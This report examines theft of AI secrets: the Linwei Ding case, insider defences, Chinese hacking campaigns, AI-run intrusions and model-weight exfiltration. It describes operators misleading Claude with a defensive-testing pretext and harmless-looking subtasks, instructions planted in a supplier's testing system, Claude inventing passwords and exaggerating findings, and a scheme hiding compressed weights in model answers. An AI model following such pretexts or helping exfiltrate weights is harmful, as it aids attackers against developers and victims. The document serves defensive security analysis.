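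The GPU material was probably the most useful to Zhisuan, because Rongshu had earlier planned to buy Nvidia GPUs. But Zhisuan had only two full-time employees, one part-time employee and no supercomputer. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone, or that he opened the files again after uploading them. The theft gave a Chinese company the chance to learn from Google's designs, but there is no public sign that any company did so.

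### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation. He had faced one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets.

Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. According to the indictment, however, only employees whose work required it could see the secrets. The jury sided with the prosecution, and in June Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial, as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge postponed deciding whether Ding had intended to benefit China's government.

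Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of his interest in state bodies came from September 2023 and later. At a hearing in June, Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April 2023 from what he did that autumn.

Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start, and that the autumn meetings carried out this plan. They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the secrets from his online account to his own computer. He was certainly dealing with state bodies by then, and prosecutors described the download as part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria objected that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

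On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. His ruling suggests that those few sentences might not have been enough. According to MLex, he found no indication that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, even late in 2023, when the evidence showed only an intention "to make money off the Chinese government". In an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, he had rejected Ding's argument that economic espionage requires the thief to have disclosed the secrets. So prosecutors had to prove Ding's state of mind at the time of the theft, but not that he had handed anything over.

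Ding's theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and on 1 September sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release.

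This was still above the standard range of zero to six months given in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Federal guidelines base the sentence for theft largely on the owner's financial loss, so a range that low suggests that prosecutors could not show a large loss. Levandowski had received a longer sentence for taking a secret from the same company, though his case involved no foreign government.

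Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Mint and NDTV Profit give $25,000. Mint and NDTV Profit both rely on KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, so they count as one source. Only the written judgment can confirm the amount.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the US has sanctioned his business network.

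### When the rival is American

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot Grok. xAI accuses Li of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are one party's claims in a civil suit, and xAI competes with OpenAI.

Li's alleged conduct resembles Ding's, in that an engineer with valid access copies files shortly before a move and the employer finds out afterwards. Section 1832, the ordinary offence of trade secret theft, applies whether the new company is in Beijing or San Francisco. The charge of economic espionage could not apply to Li on these allegations, because no foreign government would benefit.

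An American rival may well be more dangerous to the company that loses the files than a Chinese startup is. OpenAI has the compute and staff to use a new training method within weeks, whereas Zhisuan was still looking for investors. The US government has more reason to worry about the Chinese startup, because a secret that moves between two American developers does nothing to help China catch up. This difference is one reason a developer's security measures may not match what the government would like. A company worried mainly about poaching can rely on contracts and lawsuits, which work against an American competitor but do little against a foreign intelligence service.

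### Are Chinese agents already inside the leading developers?

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He had resigned from Anthropic the month before and had publicly criticised the pace of AI development.

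NDTV reports no name, incident or document to support the claim. Coxon knows how the two companies hire and how freely their staff can reach sensitive material, and considers their vetting minimal. This experience is relevant to whether spies would have an opportunity, but it doesn't show that any are present. Companies and governments usually don't tell ordinary staff about counterintelligence investigations, so a researcher would not normally know about an actual case.

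In January, the FBI described the Ding case as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but Judge Chhabria has since overturned the economic espionage verdict. Ding was an engineer who stole for his own start-up.

Still, the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there are no agents. Intelligence services hide their people, and a developer that found one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Google learned about Ding only because he promoted his company publicly. An agent who kept to his job and never looked for investors would not have exposed himself this way.

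The claim is also less dramatic than it sounds. If two companies employed 5,000 people between them, and each employee had an independent 1 in 2,200 chance of working for a Chinese intelligence service, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone could share Coxon's confidence and still trust almost every colleague. Coxon's figure also does not distinguish between an agent in the sales department and one who can copy model weights, who would be a far bigger problem.

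A developer can therefore reasonably plan as if a spy were on its staff. But the 90 percent figure is one former employee's estimate, and no public evidence confirms it.

### Defences against insiders

**Access limits** are the most basic defence. An engineer who can open only the documents needed for a current project can steal less. Courts also count such limits as a reasonable measure to protect a secret. But they slow work, because engineers solve problems by reading about other teams' systems, and a developer that releases a new model every few months will be reluctant to make them ask permission. Much of what Ding took fell within his job, so tighter limits would have reduced the amount he took but not prevented the theft.

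**A two-person rule** requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action. It suits rare, easily defined actions, such as copying a model's weights off the servers that hold them. It is little use for documents, which an engineer may open dozens of times a day. The rule also fails if the second person approves everything out of politeness. Ding's intern scanned Ding's badge for him as a favour, and testified that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began requiring staff to come to the office.

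**Logging** records who opened, copied or sent which files. Google security staff testified that the company's systems capture about six million uploads and downloads a day. If software wrongly flagged one in ten thousand of these, analysts would have 600 false alarms to check every day. A company therefore has to set its software to ignore most unusual behaviour, so a patient thief can avoid being flagged.

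The logs were very useful once Google had a reason to look at one person. When Google searched them for Ding's activity in late December 2023, it quickly found a year of uploads. The same search would probably have found them three weeks earlier, when the investigator knew that Ding had sent 66 files to a personal account, but Google took Ding's word. A rule requiring a review of an employee's full history after any confirmed upload would add little work, because it would apply to few people.

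Combining the records of Ding's badge, network connection and travel would also have helped, because each looked normal alone. The indictment describes automatic limits on network access for staff who visit China, but a company can apply such limits only if it knows where its staff are.

**Vetting** means checking a person's background before giving them access. Checks at hiring can uncover a false CV, large debts or a second employer. They would probably have found nothing against Ding, who came to Google from two established American chip companies and first contacted the recruiter more than a year after he started. Governments repeat their checks on people with security clearances because risks can arise after hiring. A developer could also repeat checks on the few employees who can reach its most valuable secrets, and require them to declare outside jobs and foreign travel.

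None of these measures stops an employee from remembering a method and describing it to someone. A developer can reduce that risk only by limiting how many people know the method and giving them reasons to stay.

### Screening by nationality

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly limits on hiring foreign nationals, like those at American aerospace companies. In practice, such limits would mainly affect Chinese citizens.

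The main argument for screening employees by their ties to China is that the Chinese government can put pressure on people with such ties. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who live in the country. An honest engineer might give in to such a threat, and no check of the engineer's own record would predict it. The talent programmes also aim their offers mainly at researchers who left China to study or work. Screening this way also saves security teams time by narrowing the search.

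The invented company figures above show both the appeal and the drawback of this argument. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens and, to take an extreme case, that all the agents are among them. Security staff could then ignore four-fifths of the workforce. But only about two of the 1,000 would be agents, so refusing to employ the whole group would exclude about 998 loyal people to keep out two. Many of them would be hard to replace, because so many of the top AI researchers in the United States trained at Chinese universities. Some would go to work for Chinese developers and legally take their tacit knowledge with them.

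Real cases do not fit the extreme assumption either. Kevin Mallory, an American who had worked for the CIA, received 20 years in prison in 2019 for passing secrets to Chinese intelligence. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files on missile-detection and related technology from a Californian employer, held both American and Chinese citizenship, according to the Department of Justice. The department identified Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor who was sentenced to 87 months for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, as Australian. If developers excluded Chinese citizens, a Chinese intelligence service would have more reason to recruit people like Mallory.

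Rules modeled on those in aerospace would not have excluded Ding, because they treat permanent residents like citizens and he had been a permanent resident since 2021, a year before his first upload. A stricter rule that covered permanent residents would conflict with American employment law. Unless the government requires it, private employers generally may not discriminate by national origin or reject citizens or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status.

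Suspicion based on origin also undermines trust in the cases that prosecutors bring. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. Ding later argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that Chhabria rejected this argument in June 2026 and accepted the prosecutors' other reasons as credible. After the failures of the China Initiative, such doubts matter because employees who expect unfair treatment are less likely to report a threat from abroad or a coworker's odd behavior.

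The case for a ban is therefore weak, but the concern that foreign governments could pressure employees is legitimate. A developer can address it by asking everyone with access to its most sensitive assets about undeclared employers, foreign income and relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. These questions would still affect people with family in China more than others, but they would also cover an American with gambling debts or an Australian with a Russian buyer. An employee who reports a threat could get help instead of losing their job.

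## Intrusion into company networks

An outsider can get a company's files by breaking into its network. Intruders can work from another country, out of reach of American police, and can attack many companies at once. US prosecutors and several security companies accuse the Chinese government of stealing technology this way, through its army, its intelligence services and private contractors. The government rejects such accusations.

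### How an intrusion unfolds

In June 2026, Google published an unusually complete account of one intrusion. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how a group that Google calls UNC6508 stayed inside a North American medical research institution for more than two years. Security companies use such labels for groups whose break-ins they can connect but whose members they often cannot name.

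To choose a target, some intruders start with a list of what a client wants. Others scan the internet for machines with a known flaw and decide afterwards which victims are interesting. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from American police, intelligence and military cyber units, describes a scanning system that processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024. A company can see scans in its logs but learns little from them about who is after its secrets, because everyone on the internet gets scanned.

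An intruder may exploit unpatched software, steal a login, use a phishing email to trick an employee into giving up a password, or enter through a supplier that already has access. UNC6508 entered in September 2023 through a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how the group got in, but saw it probing other institutions for old versions of REDCap that administrators had left running. Employees sometimes report phishing emails, but a login with a stolen password looks normal unless the company notices that it comes from an unusual place. Requiring a second proof of identity will often block such a login.

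Intruders then try to keep their access. Three months after breaking in, UNC6508 installed a program that recorded passwords as people logged in to REDCap. The program copied itself into each new version of REDCap, so updating the software did not remove it. Defenders can find such additions by comparing the installed files with the vendor's originals, but they have little reason to check a survey server that seems to work.

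The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds the most valuable files, so the intruder has to find them elsewhere, usually by taking over an administrator's account. More than a year after the break-in, UNC6508 found that a password collected from REDCap also opened such an account. This stage may be the defenders' best chance to detect the intruder, who has to use accounts and machines in ways their owners normally don't. UNC6508 made its activity harder to notice by connecting through American internet addresses, including that of a hacked router.

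The last stage is exfiltration, or moving data out of an organisation without permission. UNC6508 used an email feature meant for enforcing company policy to set up a rule that silently copied any message containing certain keywords to a Gmail account. Administrators could have found the rule, whose name was misspelt "Patroit", in their logs. Copying a few emails at a time is much harder to notice than transferring a model's weights.

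### The indictment of five army officers

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking. The officers allegedly targeted five companies and a labour union from 2006 to 2014.

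Many of the alleged thefts coincided with a negotiation or a trade dispute. In 2010 Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company over terms that included technology transfer. Prosecutors say one officer stole the designs for the plants' pipes, and in 2010 and 2011 also stole emails in which Westinghouse executives discussed their relationship with the state-owned company. In 2012 another officer allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including information about its production lines, costs and lawyers' advice on a trade case. The same officer allegedly stole the login details of nearly every employee of the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which had both a joint venture and a trade dispute with a Chinese state-owned company.

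Only some of this was technology, and much of the rest would have helped a Chinese company negotiate or fight a lawsuit but not make a better product. The indictment also alleges that Unit 61398 assigned one officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries. If that is true, the army was directly serving a company, which is much stronger evidence of state involvement than an industrial plan or a talent programme.

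No court has tested the allegations. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that the indictment was unlikely to lead to arrests, because the Chinese government would not hand over its citizens.

### APT10 and the suppliers

A managed service provider runs other companies' computer systems remotely, so it needs administrator access to its customers' networks. An intruder who breaks into one provider may be able to reach all of those networks. To each customer, the intruder's logins look like the provider's usual ones.

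In December 2018, US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with using this method as members of a group known as APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The indictment covers 2006 to 2018 and alleges attempts to steal technology and business information from at least 45 companies in a dozen states. IELR Blog (2018) reports that the attacks on service providers began around 2014.

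APT10 also allegedly stole sensitive information on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10*. That would be espionage against a government rather than theft of company technology. The charges against Zhu and Zhang, like those against the officers, remain allegations.

### Taiwan's chip companies

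Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced chips, including those that frontier developers use. In 2020 CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, reported that one group had broken into at least seven chip companies in Taiwan over the previous two years and had sought source code, software development kits and chip designs. CyCraft did not name the victims. It linked the group to China through circumstantial evidence, such as the hackers' tools and working hours.

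Hackers were still targeting the chip industry in 2025. Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports in *Phish and Chips* that three groups it considers state-sponsored sent phishing emails to chip designers, manufacturers, testers and suppliers between March and June. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, one group went after investment analysts who specialise in Taiwanese chips, and another tried to collect logins at a chip company. An analyst may know about a company's plans and customers but is unlikely to have its designs. Proofpoint can see who received the emails, but its report does not establish that the groups stole any designs.

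### The 2015 agreement

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* notes that the indictment was part of a wider American effort to establish an international norm against hacking for commercial gain. In September 2015, with the US government threatening sanctions, presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not forbid spying for national security, which both governments continued.

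The best-known measurement came from the security company FireEye, which in June 2016 reported on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. The number of successful break-ins it saw had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested other causes too, including a reorganisation of the Chinese army and the public exposure of its hackers. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so its count would also have fallen if intruders had become more careful.

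Theft continued despite the decline. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. The APT10 indictment describes thefts continuing into 2018, and that November a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. APT10's alleged sponsor was an intelligence service rather than the army, which fits the view of many analysts that the hacking moved to more skilled groups. The agreement may have reduced the number of break-ins for a while, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it caused.

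### Espionage that is not technology theft

Many of the best-known hacking campaigns from China had aims other than stealing intellectual property, though people often cite any Chinese intrusion as evidence of such theft. In August 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned that state-sponsored hackers were taking over routers at telecommunications companies and in transport, hotel and military networks. Their activity overlaps with that of a group known as Salt Typhoon. Access to a phone company helps a government follow people and their conversations, rather than helping a Chinese company build better phones. Many experts also think that some groups are preparing to disrupt essential services in a war, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*.

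QTFY, the contractor behind the two million scanning tasks, shows how the aims can overlap. The FBI, NSA and CNMF attribute the group to a company in Nanjing that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security. They list attempts on government departments, election systems, hospitals, power companies and one semiconductor company, which kept the hackers out in February 2024. Three months later, QTFY took data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors and universities, and the data may well have included technology. The group's members also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market, so the person who breaks in may not know what the eventual buyer wants.

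In June 2026 CrowdStrike called China-linked hackers the biggest espionage threat to the technology sector, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*. The claim is hard to check because CrowdStrike named none of the targeted companies. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report.

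### Attempts on AI companies and researchers

In the clearest public case of a suspected Chinese group targeting a frontier developer, the attack failed. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group known as SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. OpenAI said its defences stopped the emails from reaching corporate inboxes. It called the group "suspected" to be based in China and did not identify who directed it. Proofpoint had described a similar campaign in May 2024 against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

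In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not seen state-linked groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. By September it was reporting that both spies and extortion gangs had increasingly gone after proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The gangs stole models, prompts and source code from companies in technology, healthcare and other industries and threatened to publish them.

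Google's example of a Chinese state group was UNC6508, whose email keywords covered AI as well as military strategy, drones and medical research. Whitsell and colleagues have "high confidence" that UNC6508 carried out the break-ins, but they connect the group to the Chinese state on weaker grounds, mainly that its interests match those of earlier state-sponsored espionage. The known victims were medical and research organisations, not AI developers.

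Google has also reported that China-linked hackers were running AI models inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, 2026). The hackers were stealing compute, and their activity was harder for outsiders to see there.

Another group, which Proofpoint calls TA419, was interested in AI policy. In February 2026 it posed as an Anthropic executive and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on military uses of Claude, according to *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, by the news agency RBC-Ukraine. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House official, and invited experts to join a fake advisory committee. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes the recipients as AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, so "AI firms" in its headline is misleading.

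Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*. The July campaign seems to have reached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint has not confirmed any successful break-in. Advance knowledge of export controls would be valuable to the Chinese government, but it would not help anyone train a model.

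The most determined publicly known attempt to reach an unreleased model came from Russian-speaking criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how they planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system, which exposed the supplier's keys to several developers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, looking for an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed and that the group never entered Anthropic's systems.

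The criminals applied APT10's approach to AI by attacking companies that might have had access to the developer. A frontier developer shares early models with evaluators, cloud companies and selected customers, any of which may have weaker security than the developer. A state-linked group could try the same approach with more patience.

These reports show that Chinese state-linked groups are interested in AI research and the people around it, but none shows a group taking weights or training methods from a frontier developer. The record may be incomplete, since UNC6508 went unnoticed for more than a year.

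### How AI changes the cost of an intrusion

Breaking into a well-defended company used to take skilled people weeks or months, so even a large intelligence service had to choose its targets. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) was the first public account of a state-linked group handing most of this work to an AI model. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it, again with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

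The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the work, mostly choosing targets and approving important steps. It also said Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

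Outside researchers had several doubts about Anthropic's account. The company published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) points out that Anthropic also did not reveal how it detected the intrusion or connected it to China. Some researchers questioned how new the campaign was, since the hackers relied largely on common, freely available tools. Anthropic also has an interest in the story, because it sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for tighter chip export controls on China.

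Anthropic is well placed to know what people did with Claude, so its description of the method deserves more trust than its attribution. Its figure for the share of the work done by humans is less certain, because it could not see what the hackers did elsewhere. Later evidence supports the general trend. Google has reported that another China-linked group tried to build an automated attack system with Google's Gemini model, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar methods used by Russian spies, criminals and activists.

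That report also describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Their AI agents searched for flaws in security products while the operators were away, and one of these workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not establish that a state ordered it. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign of government involvement, but they can no longer do so if students have the same tools. AI may also make it harder to connect one break-in with another. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* discusses a group with seven families of remote-access software, five of them previously unknown. The security company Bitdefender links the group to China with only medium confidence.

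The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested whether AI models can break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network, included no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had done so. They had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research, which a technology thief would want. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

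GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 2025 campaign had 30 targets, and attacking that many such networks at this price would cost about $5,000.

Real attacks would be harder than this test. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own defences. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. But AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guide.

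Saving skilled labour probably matters more to an intelligence service than saving money. A service that no longer has to ration its best hackers can attack small suppliers as well as the developer itself. AI can also help an intruder work out which files are valuable. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Developers can watch how customers use their models and ban the attackers they find, but they can't do this when hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, because they have trailed the best models by four to six months. His forecast is an extrapolation, and AISI has cautioned that its earlier measurements of the gap don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce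 the most recent jumps. Haigh advises patching flaws within hours rather than days, taking neglected systems off the internet and watching continuously for intruders. Most of these measures would also have helped against UNC6508.

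## Theft of model weights

An intruder or disloyal employee who steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run in one set of files, without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. The study also introduced the five security levels that people now use to judge how well a developer protects its weights.

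The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy or control how it is used. Developers check accounts, filter requests and watch for misuse on their own servers, so these safeguards do not apply to a copy running elsewhere. They also train their models to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training.

Developers keep some models to themselves for weeks or months before the public can use them. Rivals cannot distill a model during this period because they cannot query it, but a thief can copy its weights. The Russian-speaking criminals described in Anthropic's September report sought an unreleased model.

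### What the thief still lacks

A thief still needs chips to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a small group of users would be cheap to serve, though millions of customers would not.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and software that runs the model efficiently. According to RAND, a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The software may take more work if the owner designed the model around its own chips. Chinese developers already run very large models of their own, so these requirements would probably delay them but not stop them.

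Model weight files do not contain the training data or the methods that produced the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic secrets behind them, but a thief would still have to work out most of what the owner knows about building the next model.

### The ways in

To find out how someone might steal weights, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists. They listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

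Four of the classes are ordinary hacking. An intruder can run unauthorised code on a machine, steal or guess a login, break the access control system, or bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server. The UNC6508 hackers who targeted medical research ran their own code and stole logins.

Other attacks exploit flaws in machine-learning software or try to reconstruct a model from its answers. An intelligence service may tap cables, pick up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, or reach computers that have no network connection. It may go through a supplier, as APT10 allegedly did, or break into a building. It can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

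Good protection against one class of attack does little against the others. A company with an excellent firewall can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. The experts judged that state intelligence services could carry out eight of the 38 attack methods that criminals and insiders could not, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered those eight. The experts largely agreed on the risk from ordinary hacking but differed much more on physical break-ins, suppliers and human agents, perhaps because fewer of them had seen such operations.

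### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People, time and budget | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
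| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated servers, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
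| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | A network with no outside connection, armed guards, eight independent layers |

Insiders are at the same level as criminal groups, despite having far less money, because they already have access. For theft by a state, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. A developer at SL3 is therefore exposed to fairly routine espionage, even if no government has made it a top priority.

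The definition of SL5 cautiously describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. The experts also disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The levels are a rough guide, and no one inspects or certifies compliance with them. RAND calls it difficult and even controversial to judge which real systems meet them. The levels also reflect what attackers could do in 2024. AI models can now carry out much of an intrusion, so a criminal group with $1 million can probably attempt more than RAND assumed. Defenders can use AI too, so it is unclear how much attackers have gained overall.

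### Size as a defence

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder would need about 28 hours to copy it over a network at 10 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, which is less likely to attract attention, it would take about 12 days. A written description of a training method could be copied almost instantly at either speed.

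A developer can slow the transfer further by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers may run any code they like on the weights, but the server returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to extract. RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers worked together to steal a one-terabyte model, they would need 20 months.

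For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that can leave through all connections combined to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. The hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited capacity, because an intruder with an administrator's account could change a limit set in software.

The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because a thief may not need the whole file. A model often works acceptably with four bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual sixteen. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and some of those components might be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. Even at 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy a tenth of a terabyte in 28 hours.

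Limits on outgoing data are easiest to apply to research machines. The servers that answer customers have to send out large amounts of data all day, and the experts disagreed about limiting their output. Some called limits an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought limits would fail to stop theft and would seriously harm the service.

### Compressing the weights first

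*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a thief could shrink a model before sending it out. Developers also compress models, but they need the compressed versions to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy that runs poorly at first and repair it later with more training.

The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, trained them briefly to recover lost performance, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5 before compression and 54.9 after it was compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though the ratio is about 14. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the model scored 48.4.

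The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at 1.5 bits, where it had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, so the two results are hard to compare.

The paper also suggests that thieves could compress large models 100-fold or more. The evidence comes mainly from a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not repair the model or test what it could still do. Frontier models are many times larger, and a multiple-choice exam may miss damage that would show up in long, difficult tasks. The study shows that heavy compression can work on a small model, but how well it works on a frontier model is still unknown.

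To estimate what compression would mean for a theft, Brown and colleagues imagined an intruder who already controls the servers that answer customers. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customer accounts. The time needed follows from a simple formula:

days needed = size of the compressed model ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of that data that can hide something)

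They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, 32-fold compression, 200,000 fake accounts active every day, and answers in which a tenth of the data could be hidden content. These assumptions give the following times.

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| Text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
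| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |

The paper's claim that compression cuts the time from months to days matches the second row. But it depends on 32-fold compression, and the smaller model had already lost eight points at slightly lower compression. The type of output a service sends to its customers matters even more than compression. Stealing weights this way is far harder when the service offers only text than when it also produces images and speech.

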